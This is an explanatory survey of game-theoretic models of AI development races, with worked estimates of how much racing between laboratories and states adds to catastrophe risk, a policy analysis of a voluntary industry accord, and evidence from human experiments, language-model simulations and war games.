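| Enmity e | Chance of a decisive effect p | Payoff from waiting | Payoff from deploying | Choice |
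|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | −0.50 | −0.36 | Deploys |
| 0.2 | 50% | −0.20 | −0.21 | Waits |
| 0.5 | 20% | −0.50 | −0.51 | Waits |

The laggard gambles only if it is both hostile and fairly capable. If such a laggard caught up, it could build an equally powerful system that it understood better, with a risk of, say, 1 percent instead of 11, so a close race is safer than an uneven one. If there is less enmity or the laggard is weaker, catching up makes the race more dangerous, because a state that would have held back now competes. When two states are level, each expects an even chance of winning if it waits, so it gains half as much from deploying early. Even then, a 1 percent risk deters them only if pe is at most 0.02.

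In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a follower that races to catch up adds no danger, because only the leader's capability matters. That assumption is too optimistic when the follower is hostile and barely understands its own system. The leader may also deploy early to end the race before the follower risks deploying its own system. Stafford and colleagues find that reducing enmity never increases the risk, but helping or hindering the follower can. They report the safest equilibrium in each case, so a real race between hostile states could be more dangerous than their results suggest.

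### Races among many developers

In evolutionary models, developers copy strategies that earn more instead of planning carefully, so those strategies spread. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers who race in pairs. A safe developer completes one step of the race per round, and an unsafe one completes s steps. The first to finish wins a large prize, but a developer that is always unsafe has a chance p of losing everything it has earned.

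Suppose s is 1.5, p is 60 percent, and the prize is worth 100 for each round that a safe developer needs. An unsafe developer finishes in two thirds of the time, so its prize is worth 150 a round, but it has only a 40 percent chance of keeping its winnings. Ignoring the small profits along the way, the average payoffs per round are as follows.

| Developer's choice | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
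|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 60 | 30 |

The developers would all be better off if everyone were safe, but an unsafe developer earns more than a safe one whether its rival is safe or unsafe. Developers are better off with everyone safe if p is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33 percent here. Safety spreads through imitation only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 percent. Han and colleagues conclude that a short race needs regulation when p is between these values. Above 78 percent, developers choose safety anyway, and below 33 percent, they earn more if everyone is unsafe.

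Watching a rival doesn't help much in a short race. Han and colleagues include a strategy that starts safe and then copies the rival's previous move. Against an unsafe rival, this strategy is half a step behind after the first round and never catches up. In a very long race, the profits from each round matter more than the final prize, so copying and unconditional safety both do better. Developers can then be more careful than is in their own interest, and Han and colleagues suggest encouraging risk-taking when p is low.

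That advice depends on who is harmed when a system fails. In their main model, a failure wipes out the unsafe developer's earnings and harms no one else. They report that their results also hold if the race's participants share the loss. But even then the model leaves out harm to bystanders, and a developer that fails ends up with nothing, which is hardly worse than losing the race. The case for encouraging risk-taking therefore doesn't apply to a system that could kill people who aren't in the race.

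Who competes with whom also affects how common unsafe development is. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulated developers on different networks. Unsafe development was about as common when everyone competed with four neighbours as when everyone competed with everyone. It was much rarer when a few developers had many competitors and most had few. A regulator might therefore influence a whole industry by focusing on the firms with the most competitors. These models describe the many companies that build products with AI better than the handful of frontier laboratories, which have few rivals to imitate and can plan ahead.

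### Catching a secret advance in time

Governments can agree to pause instead of relying on tacit restraint, but each then has to notice and respond to a violation in time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower needs twelve months to catch up, which is the AI Futures Project's estimate for China.

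In Gan's scenario, the total risk from both countries rises from 80 to 97 percent if the leader alone adopts the ceiling on monthly danger and the follower keeps racing. The risk rises because the follower can catch up late in the takeoff, at a high and dangerous level of capability. With a single developer, the same ceiling cut the risk to 65 percent.

A mutual pause of 12 months lowers the total risk to 27 percent, and one of 24 months lowers it to 7 percent. These figures assume that the first country to complete the takeoff can also end the danger from the other's systems. If it can't, the 24-month pause leaves a risk of 79 percent. An analyst who uses the lower figures has to explain how the first country would end that danger.

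Gan asks whether both countries would keep such an agreement. In an illustrative example, each country gets 2.5 from complying, 3.2 from a secret advance that the other doesn't answer in time, and 1.0 from an open race. A country complies if its probability of being caught in time is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or 32 percent. When catching up takes twelve months, inspectors can reach that probability even if they need 31 months on average to find a violation.

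Inspectors have less time to detect a secret programme the later in the pause it starts. Both countries' computing power keeps growing, so a programme that starts later catches up faster, even though the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed. Inspectors then have to work faster, which costs more. The pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will pay more than that for monitoring.

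| Months into the pause | Time needed to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The agreement stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months, or after 10.9 months if the leader needs two months to restart its programme after an alarm. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement worthwhile for 31.8 months, while doubling it makes an agreement too expensive from the start. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so an agreement would need about 2.7 times as much monitoring and would be too expensive at the original monitoring cost.

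This kind of deterrent provides little protection if someone cheats anyway. At the minimum level of monitoring, a secret advance would succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent at the start of the pause would cost each country about 5.2, far more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement.

The threat to restart must also be credible. When Gan uses the takeoff scenario's risks instead of the illustrative ones, an immediate race carries an 80 percent risk. The leader would rather let the follower overtake it than race, so no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is safe enough to make the threat credible, and the agreement can hold until month 10.4.

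All these dates assume that overtaking the paused leader is enough to decide the race. In the scenario, a leader that waited out the full planned pause of 36 months would still complete the takeoff first, so the follower would gain much less by cheating if only finishing first mattered.

### Choosing a model

An analyst should begin with what rivals can observe. If they can't see each other's choices until it is too late to respond, a model with a single decision is enough. If they can see them in time, the choice of model depends on whether they can still stop.

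| Situation | Model to start with | Inputs that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals see each other's internal progress and can pause and resume | Fudenberg and Koh | Hazard, speed of safety progress, growth given up |
| Rivals see only deployed systems | Fudenberg and Koh, with hidden capabilities | Delay before deployment, strength of rivalry |
| Countries have agreed to pause and can inspect each other | Gan | Time to detect, respond and catch up |
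| One side is about to take an irreversible step | *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | Loser's share of the prize, relative safety of the two systems |
| A hostile rival knows it is behind | Stafford and colleagues | Enmity, quality of the rival's present system |
| Many developers imitate one another and mostly bear their own losses | Han and colleagues | Length of the race, chance of failure |

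An analyst may need more than one model to describe a single race. A laboratory can stop a training run and resume it later, but it can't recall an AI system once the public has been able to download it. The analyst could therefore use a pacing model for the months of development and a preemption model for the decision to release. Pacing may then fail near the end of development, because each laboratory expects the other to release first.

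The result in each model depends on who bears the harm. In the example with a cutoff of 0.1 a year, a catastrophe costs each firm only its future profits. If a law also made each firm pay for outside losses of 6.67 times its yearly profit at the time of the catastrophe, and could collect the money, the hazard at which joint pacing becomes as good as joint racing would fall by half, to 0.05 a year.

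## A worked estimate for a race between three laboratories

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* turns the single-developer takeoff model into a model of a race by adding rivals, a prize and a catastrophe that harms every competitor. It then works through an estimate of race-added risk, starting from the takeoff model's expert judgements of 18 months and a 75 percent risk at full speed. The result is an illustrative scenario in an unreviewed working paper. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the code, and reports checking all of Claude's output.

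### Adding rivals, a prize and a shared catastrophe

Three laboratories each choose what share of their own compute to put into capability research, and keep that share fixed for the whole takeoff. Each uses another 5 percent for safety research and the rest to serve customers. The laboratories can't respond to one another's progress, so each makes only one decision, although the model does include dates.

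Each laboratory that gets through the takeoff has a business worth B. The one that ends up leading the market also wins a prize, which Gan sets at 3B. The three businesses and the prize are together worth 6B, so the prize's share of the total, π, is 0.5. Each month of lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ is the contest sensitivity. With κ at 0.075, a laboratory a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with one third if all three are level.

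A catastrophe caused by any of the three leaves them all with nothing. A laboratory's expected payoff is therefore

e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (B + 3Bp),

where H is the cumulative hazard from all three laboratories, T is the month in which this one completes the takeoff, p is its chance of winning the prize, and r is the discount rate of 0.25 percent a month. Each laboratory contributes a third of the hazard that a single developer would create at the same pace. The payoff leaves out revenue earned during the takeoff, as well as everyone else's gains and losses.

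### The hurdle for another month of delay

Suppose the three laboratories are level and one of them considers finishing a month earlier. Its chance of winning the 3B prize would rise by 0.075 × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 1.67 percentage points, which is worth 0.05B. If there is no catastrophe, it expects to receive B plus a third of 3B, or 2B, so the better odds add 2.5 percent. Receiving the money a month sooner adds another 0.25 percent, for a total gain of 2.75 percent.

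The laboratory weighs this against the extra danger. Let V be the value of a month, here the cut in cumulative hazard if all three laboratories took a month longer. One laboratory's delay achieves only a third of that cut, so it accepts the delay only if V/3 is at least 2.75 percent, which means that V must be at least 8.25 percent. For N laboratories, the condition is

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. The hurdle is much lower under a common rule that makes all three laboratories finish a month later. Nobody's odds of winning change, so the whole cut in hazard counts, and the only loss is from waiting a month longer for the money. A delay is therefore worthwhile under the rule if V is at least r, or 0.25 percent. To justify a month of delay, a racing laboratory needs it to add 33 times as much safety as the common rule requires.

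The value of an extra month depends on how fast the laboratories are going. The extra month here comes from cutting the research share slightly throughout the takeoff, not from pausing for a month at a chosen date. At a research share of 50 percent, the additional safety knowledge lowers H by about 0.108 and the longer exposure to dangerous systems raises it by about 0.026, so the month has a value of about 8.25 percent. As the laboratories slow down, there is less hazard left for a further month to remove.

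| Compute for capability research | Length of the takeoff | Value of a month | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18 months | 8.25% | 75% |
| 11% | 28 months | 5.0% | 53% |
| 3.1% | 37 months | 2.75% | 33% |
| 0.33% | 55 months | 0.75% | 12% |
| 0.06% | 69 months | 0.25% | 6% |

The outcome is in the row of this table where the value of a month equals the hurdle. The laboratories would gain more than they lose from another month of delay at any faster pace, and less than they lose at any slower one.

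### Fitting the contest sensitivity

Gan chooses κ so that racing laboratories put half of their compute into capability research. At that share, a month is worth 8.25 percent. Discounting accounts for Nr, or 0.75 percent, so the contest must account for the other 7.5 percent. Dividing that by the two rivals gives κπ = 3.75 percent, and since π is 0.5, κ must be 0.075.

The calculation fixes only the product of κ and π. If the prize were a quarter of the total value instead of half, κ would be 0.15, and a year's lead would multiply the odds by 6 instead of 2.5. If the prize were three quarters, κ would be 0.05, and a year's lead would multiply the odds by only 1.8. Choosing between these cases is so far a guess, though evidence on how often customers switch to a newer and better model could help.

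The model therefore assumes that the laboratories race and calculates how they would behave under other conditions, such as a common rule or a different number of competitors.

### The estimate of race-added risk

| Who sets the pace | Compute for capability research | Length of the takeoff | Chance of catastrophe | Expected payoff of each laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each laboratory for itself | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 0.48B |
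| A common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% | 0.98B |
| A common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% | 1.59B |

Race-added risk is 69 percentage points compared with the unlimited rule and 28 compared with the limited one. The payoffs, which follow from the formula above, show the same trap as in the game between developers A and B. Each laboratory would be more than three times as well off under the unlimited rule than in the race. Waiting another 51 months reduces the present value of its winnings by 12 percent but raises the chance of surviving to collect them from 25 to 94 percent.

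A research share of 0.06 percent is so small that the takeoff ends after 69 months only because compute keeps doubling every six months. By then each laboratory has about 2,900 times its initial compute, so 0.06 percent of the new total is more than everything it started with. Companies probably could not pay for almost six years of such growth while their models barely improved. The 69 months are therefore a poor guide to how long a real agreement would last, and the 28-point figure is more useful to a government worried about foreign rivals.

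Twelve months of delay can bring the risk below 47 percent. The rule in the table sets only the share for capability research and leaves safety research at 5 percent. The compute floors described earlier also raise the safety share to 25 percent, and they lower the risk to 16 percent. Measured against that 16 percent, race-added risk would be 59 points, about half of it because the floors also require more safety research.

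### Dividing the added risk between two causes

Racing laboratories have two reasons to go faster than the common rule would allow. They are competing for the prize, and each counts only the threat to its own business when it speeds up, although the extra danger threatens all three. Gan removes each reason separately to see how much of the 69 points it explains.

Removing the contest means that a lottery decides which laboratory gets the prize. If the unpaid share is removed instead, the laboratories still compete for the prize, but each counts the whole loss its own speed could cause.

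| What still drives the laboratories | Hurdle | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The contest and the unpaid share | 8.25% | 75% |
| The contest alone | 2.75% | 33% |
| The unpaid share alone | 0.75% | 12% |
| Neither | 0.25% | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, and then removing the unpaid share lowers it to 6 percent. The contest accounts for 63 of the 69 percentage points, or 91 percent of the reduction. In the opposite order, removing the unpaid share lowers the risk from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the contest lowers it to 6 percent, so the contest accounts for only 39 percent of the reduction. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 percent.

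The order in which the two causes are removed matters because they multiply each other. A laboratory that counts the whole loss needs an extra 2.5 percent from a month of delay to make up for its worse odds of winning. One that counts a third of the loss needs three times as much, or 7.5 percent. Removing either cause also removes the part of the risk that depends on both, so that part is attributed to whichever cause is removed first. Quoting the 91 percent alone would therefore make the contest look like almost the whole problem.

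Removing the contest would by itself close 91 percent of the gap, and making laboratories count the whole loss would by itself close 61 percent. The figures add up to more than 100 percent because a government that had already done one would gain less from doing the other. It could weaken the contest by having the winner share the prize. To make laboratories count the whole loss, it would have to charge them for risk in advance, since none of them could pay after a catastrophe.

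Gan also calculates that the contest accounts for 94 percent of the difference between the racing hurdle and the hurdle under the common rule. This figure follows almost entirely from how the model was fitted. With the research share, the discount rate and the number of laboratories fixed, κ is set to account for whatever gap remains, so the figure would be the same for a large prize or a small one. It therefore can't count as evidence that commercial rivalry drives real laboratories.

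### Two or four laboratories

The number of laboratories affects both parts of the hurdle. Each additional laboratory is another rival to take the prize from, and it lowers the share of the total loss that each laboratory counts. Gan holds the prize, each business's value and each laboratory's compute constant when changing the number of laboratories.

| Laboratories | Hurdle | Compute for capability research | Length of the takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
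|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

With four laboratories, a month of delay is not valuable enough to reach the hurdle at any pace, so the laboratories put everything except the 5 percent for safety into capability research. The risk rises by only 6 points because they can't go any faster. Merging two of the original three laboratories would lower the risk by 22 points.

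These results use the convention that three laboratories at a given pace are together as dangerous as one. If each laboratory instead adds the same danger however many there are, Gan's formula gives a hurdle of 7.5 percent with two laboratories and 8.0 percent with four, both slightly below the 8.25 percent with three. A fourth laboratory would slow the others a little, because each would be less likely to win the prize, but it would also add its own hazard. The total risk would be about 56 percent with two laboratories and about 83 percent with four. These figures are close to those in the table, but most of the change now comes from the number of dangerous systems and little from haste.

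### One laboratory slows down alone

Now suppose that one of the three laboratories adopts the common rule's pace and the others remain free to choose.

| Research share of the restrained laboratory | Rivals' research share | Risk if it is alone | Risk if all three adopt its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In the first row, restraint by one laboratory achieves 27 percent of the reduction in probability that the common rule would achieve. This restraint and the rivals' response together remove about 41 percent of the cumulative hazard that the rule would remove, so part of the shortfall comes from converting hazard into probability.

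The rivals slow down because the restrained laboratory is now four years behind and has almost no chance of winning. Each rival now has only one serious competitor, so its hurdle falls from 8.25 to about 7.5 percent. If the rivals had stayed at 50 percent, the risk would have been 61 percent.

With three laboratories, rivals slow down in response to a small cut only if the prize is worth more than 3B. If it is worth less, they speed up, because a lead changes a laboratory's odds more when those odds are closer to even. Gan's prize is exactly 3B, so a very small cut has no effect on the rivals.

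If one laboratory holds back, the world is safer, but that laboratory's expected payoff falls from 0.48B to about 0.38B, while each rival's rises to about 1.02B. A laboratory that cared only about its own payoff would therefore wait for another to hold back first.

A promise by all three has the opposite weakness. Suppose they agree on 0.06 percent and one laboratory secretly uses 7.7 percent. It finishes 39 months before the others and has a 90 percent chance of winning the prize. Its expected payoff rises from 1.59B to about 2.68B, while the expected payoff of each of the others falls to about 0.75B. The risk rises from 6 to 22 percent. The calculation assumes that the others never notice, which is unlikely over 30 months.

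### More safety research without a limit on speed

A government might require every laboratory to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety research without regulating the pace. If the pace stayed the same, this would lower the risk from 75 to about 46 percent. But the laboratories respond by putting the remaining 75 percent of their compute into capability research, so the risk falls only to 53.6 percent. Under a common rule with the same safety share, it would be 4.1 percent.

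In this outcome the laboratories leave no compute for customers, because the payoff does not include revenue. A company that needs its customers would speed up less, so the risk would probably be between 46 and 53.6 percent. Even 53.6 percent is a reduction of 21 percentage points, more than one laboratory achieves by almost stopping its own capability research.

Better safety research has a similar effect. If a month of it produced 25 percent more knowledge, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent at an unchanged pace. But with more knowledge, another month of delay has less hazard left to remove, while the racing hurdle is unchanged. The laboratories therefore raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, and the risk falls only to 66 percent. This increase cancels about 22 percent of the cut in cumulative hazard, or 26 percent of the cut in probability.

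A common rule would also allow a faster pace, with research rising from 0.06 to 0.22 percent of compute, but the risk would still fall from 5.8 to 4.9 percent. The risk added by the race would fall from 69 to about 61 percentage points. The improvement reduces risk more in the race because there is more risk to remove.

### Publishing all capability research

Only one of the changes Gan considers brings the laboratories to the common rule's pace without limiting research. Every laboratory would publish its capability findings immediately, so all would work from the same knowledge and complete the takeoff together. A laboratory that did more research would speed up its rivals as much as itself, so it could not gain a lead, and the contest would disappear.

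Publication also removes the incentive to speed up at others' risk. When a laboratory with private findings speeds up, it gets the whole benefit of its own earlier arrival but bears only a third of the loss. When findings are shared, its research moves the common arrival date by a third as much, and adds a third as much danger, as if all three laboratories had done the same. Because the benefit and the danger shrink in the same proportion, the laboratory chooses the same amount of research as the industry would as a whole. Average research falls to 0.06 percent of compute, and the risk falls to 6 percent.

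Publication would be less effective in practice than in the model. A laboratory that published three months late would keep a three-month lead, and one that kept its best ideas secret would still have a reason to race. Published findings would also reach foreign competitors and new companies, which the model leaves out. These could add hazard and might not slow down. Disclosing only how capable a system is, or how much compute goes to safety, wouldn't have the same effect as publishing, because the leader would still be ahead.

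The proposal also assumes that research affects a laboratory only through timing and danger. If research also took compute away from paying customers, each laboratory would want the others to do it. That would slow capability research further, but if the laboratories shared safety findings too, they might neglect safety research for the same reason.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four commitments. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and appoint a board committee to oversee the results. The companies' leaders had suggested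 slowing development before the summit, but the Accord sets no limit on speed.

According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies in the Accord agreed in December to hire auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the Accord names no common government-appointed auditor or single method of testing.

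In Gan's model, the Accord doesn't slow the race, because it leaves the racing hurdle unchanged. A laboratory still gains 2.75 percent by finishing a month earlier and still counts only a third of the resulting loss. The Accord can lower the risk only by leading to more or better safety research. If audits led every laboratory to devote 25 percent of its compute to safety, which the Accord doesn't require, the risk would be 53.6 percent, as calculated above.

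This conclusion rests on the assumption that the Accord has no effect on research shares, so it isn't evidence about what auditors will do. The companies have also promised to fix any problems that the audits find, and repairs take time. If repairs added a month to every laboratory's takeoff, spread evenly over its course, cumulative hazard would fall by about 0.08 and the risk from 75 to about 73 percent. This delay wouldn't change any laboratory's odds of winning, so the laboratories would have less reason to resist it than a delay that affected only one of them. But audits that held up only public releases might not slow research inside the companies.

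Enforcement wouldn't change the result much. The Accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, although the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* points out that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish companies that break public promises. The text also allows that Congress may later turn the commitments into law. Either way, the government would enforce audits and controls, and each company could still choose its own pace.

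A common rule on research shares would raise a different legal problem, because competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law. Gan notes that the US Department of Justice judges qualifying research ventures and work on common standards case by case, weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. He argues that an agreement on safety or the pace of research differs from one on prices or output, but the model has no prices or demand, so it can't show that customers would be better off.

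## Testing an estimate

The three-laboratory estimate of 69 percentage points depends on a few judgements and an assumption about how companies behave. An analyst can test it by changing the inputs to see how much the result changes, and then by comparing the assumed behaviour with that of real people and companies.

### Changing the inputs

The danger at full speed matters most. When Gan lowers it from 75 to 25 percent, race-added risk falls to 21 points, but the risk under the common rule hardly changes, because laboratories that face less danger have less reason to wait. The rule then lets them put 0.72 percent of their compute into capability research instead of 0.06 percent. The contest's share of the gap, averaged over the two orders of removal, also falls from 65 to 44 percent.

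The table changes one input at a time. Gan refits the contest sensitivity when the danger is 25 percent. The 10 percent row isn't in his paper and comes from scaling down his hazard curve.

| Input changed | Risk in the race | Risk under the common rule | Race-added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 6% | 69 points |
| Danger at full speed is 25% | 25% | 4% | 21 points |
| Danger at full speed is 10% | 12% | 4% | 8 points |
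| Safety research is 25% less productive | 89% | 7% | 82 points |
| Safety research is 50% more productive | 59% | 4% | 55 points |
| Contest sensitivity is halved | 49% | 6% | 43 points |
| Contest sensitivity is doubled | 81% | 6% | 76 points |
| Takeoff lasts 9 months | 77% | 10% | 67 points |
| Takeoff lasts 36 months | 66% | 4% | 62 points |

A fourfold change in the length of the takeoff moves the result by only 5 points, so an analyst with time to improve only one input should work on the estimate of the danger.

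Changing inputs one at a time can still mislead, because people's estimates of them tend to be correlated. Someone who thinks safety research is very productive will often also think the danger is low, and the two changes together would reduce race-added risk more than either would alone. The analyst should also run the model on complete sets of inputs that one person could believe.

### When the model cannot reproduce the race

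For some inputs, no contest sensitivity makes racing laboratories choose the 50 percent research share to which Gan fits the model.

The first case is when the danger at full speed is below about 11.8 percent. At a given pace, the value of a month of delay is proportional to the cumulative hazard. If the danger is 10 percent, a month of delay at the assumed pace cuts the hazard by only 0.63 percent. Three laboratories would accept the delay only if it cut the hazard by at least 0.75 percent, even if being ahead made no difference to who wins the prize. They would therefore go faster than the assumed pace even without a contest, and the model could produce the assumed pace only if the prize rewarded arriving late.

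This failure means that the assumed danger, discount rate and pace can't all be right if the rest of the model is. The laboratories could still be racing. At 10 percent danger they would put all the compute they could into capability research, and race-added risk would be the 8 points in the table. The most obvious possible error is in the payoff, which leaves out revenue from customers during the takeoff. That revenue would give a laboratory a reason to use some compute for something other than research. An analyst who believes the danger is low needs a model that includes this revenue before drawing any conclusion about the race.

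The fit also fails when the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. A shorter takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so each month of delay exposes everyone to more hazard. With a nine-month takeoff, each month of delay adds 6.4 percent to the cumulative hazard from this exposure, compared with 2.6 percent for an 18-month takeoff. The benefit of extra safety knowledge is about 11 percent in both cases. With the shorter takeoff, the value of a month peaks when laboratories put 16 percent of their compute into capability research, and falls if they go faster. A laboratory whose rivals put half of their compute into capability research would do better by almost stopping or by going as fast as it can than by matching them, so half is no longer an equilibrium.

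If the analyst keeps the original contest sensitivity instead of refitting it, the laboratories go as fast as they can and race-added risk is 67 points. A short takeoff therefore casts doubt on the assumed pace but barely changes the estimate. This case is worth reporting because the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this period range from 9 to 18 months.

Gan finds the same kind of failure when a year's pause would leave a risk above about 49 percent. The fitted model therefore cannot handle an expert's estimate that such a pause would lower the risk only from 75 to 50 percent. An analyst who dropped such cases without reporting it would keep only the inputs consistent with the assumed race.

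### What the fit cannot separate

The fit determines only the product of the contest sensitivity κ and the prize's share of total value π. That is enough to estimate race-added risk for three equal laboratories, which is 69 points for any κ and π with that product, but predictions about anything else depend on their individual values.

| Prize's share of total value | Risk with two laboratories | Rivals' response to a small cut by one of three laboratories |
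|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 57% | They speed up |
| 50% | 53% | None |
| 75% | about 49% | They slow down |

So the same fit is consistent with one laboratory's restraint spreading or not spreading. The profits of market leaders in similar industries would help estimate π.

The 50 percent research share is also an assumption. If Gan fits the model to a share of 25 percent, race-added risk is 60 points, and at 75 percent it is 73 points. These changes are modest, but the share could also have a cause other than the contest for the prize. If laboratories spend half of their compute on research because customers pay well for better models, weakening the contest would slow them much less than Gan calculates.

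### Safety effort and danger after the takeoff

Gan also fixes safety research at 5 percent of compute, whether the laboratories race or follow the common rule. If safety research took 25 percent in both cases, race-added risk would be about 50 points. If it took 25 percent under the common rule but stayed at 5 percent in the race, race-added risk would be 71 points. An estimate with fixed safety effort therefore leaves out one of the main fears about competition, that it will make companies neglect safety research.

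The model counts no danger after the takeoff ends, because Gan argues that a top-level AI still under human control could help to align its successors. But in the race, the last system carries a state hazard of about 0.60 a month when the takeoff ends, and this hazard might not disappear immediately. If it lasted another three months, falling only as fast as ordinary safety research lowers it, the risk in the race would be 95 percent. Under the common rule, the laboratories know far more about safety by then, and the risk would be only 8 percent. Race-added risk would therefore rise from 69 to 87 percentage points, even if every laboratory kept the same pace.

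### Reporting a range

Suppose that an analyst who is unsure about the danger gives a probability of 20 percent to the case with 75 percent danger, 50 percent to the case with 25 percent, and 30 percent to the case with 10 percent. The average race-added risk is then

0.2 × 69 + 0.5 × 21 + 0.3 × 8 = 27 points.

The report should give the 8, 21 and 69 along with the 27. A reader who disagrees with the weights can then apply others.

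Averages across models are less useful, because models can differ on the direction of an effect. In Gan's model, more danger increases race-added risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, enough danger makes racing impossible to sustain, so race-added risk can fall to zero. If an analyst thinks there is a 60 percent chance that laboratories race as Gan describes and a 40 percent chance that they pace each other safely, the average race-added risk is 41 points, which is wrong in both cases. A government deciding whether to make laboratories more visible to one another needs each model's figure, since the policy may change which model applies.

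### People in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment in which people played the two-company race described earlier. The researchers recruited 471 people online in 2024 and 2025 and analysed the choices of 338 of them. The prize was worth £2, and a winner who had always chosen unsafe development had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing everything, depending on the group.

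The data did not support either of the two predictions the researchers had published in advance. They had expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they had expected people's taste for risk, measured by a choice of gambles, to affect how they played.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices by people | Unsafe choices predicted by an evolutionary model |
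|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 99% |
| 60% | 56% | 98% |
| 90% | 56% | 2% |

*Humans Are More Diverse* produced the predictions in the last column by reconstructing the experimenters' model with its main settings. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 7. The model predicts an almost complete switch to safety, but people barely changed how they played. This is a reason for caution about any estimate in which competitors respond sharply to danger, including Gan's.

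The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the strongest was that people tended to follow their rival. In one regression, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just made one. But the association was weaker, and just short of statistical significance, in the type of regression they had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. Part of this association may therefore come from differences between pairs.

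The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It is clearest when both players have just been safe, but even then the effect is barely significant, and only in the version that accounts for a player's first choice. When a player has just been unsafe and the rival safe, the estimated effect is slightly in the opposite direction.

The experiment gives some support to models in which competitors respond to one another, such as Fudenberg and Koh's, over models with a single decision. However, participants had at most two minutes for each choice.

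### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* had seven language models play the same game, recorded 60 sequences of choices for each, and compared them with the published data on people. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
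| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but its rival's last move hardly affected its choices, while people's choices depended mostly on that move. Claude Opus 5 came closer than people did to what theory predicts, choosing the unsafe option in nearly every decision at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest.

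In the models that the researchers tested this way, changing the instructions to describe a very daring executive instead of a very cautious one raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. An analyst who used language models to simulate laboratories could therefore get almost any answer by describing the executives differently.

It is also unclear whether the seven models understood the game, because the researchers tested comprehension only on a separate small model, Qwen2.5-7B. That model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out what would happen next only 22 percent of the time.

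The study also ran races with different numbers of competitors, all copies of GPT-5-nano. The share of unsafe choices was 16 percent with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. That share didn't rise steadily, but the payoffs and instructions changed along with the number of players, so the comparison can't show whether more competitors alone make a race more dangerous.

### War games

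War games let people negotiate, lie and form alliances, which the experiment did not allow. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and AI companies. An interviewer asked the three lead facilitators what they had seen between 2020 and 2024.

They said that companies generally raced, and often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. Deception was common. For example, a company would sign a treaty against advancing its research and carry on in secret. Governments usually reacted late, and hasty agreements near the end often broke down. The best outcomes came when teams recognised the danger early and spent years of game time building trust and ways to verify agreements.

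This is poor evidence about how often real companies would race, because the designers built the game so that companies pull ahead unless governments act early. The facilitators also relied on their own impressions and had no comparison group.

But the sessions do suggest dangers an estimate may have left out. Teams often stole each other's models, and the losing side sometimes used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Gan's three-laboratory model includes neither theft nor war. Several teams often finished on the same turn, and the game then checked each system's safety separately. That counts against models in which only the winner's system is dangerous.

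### Competition and safety in other industries

Other industries offer evidence from companies with real money at stake. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State. Garages with more local competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. The drivers wanted a pass and the public suffered the pollution, much as a customer may want a powerful AI system whose dangers fall on others.

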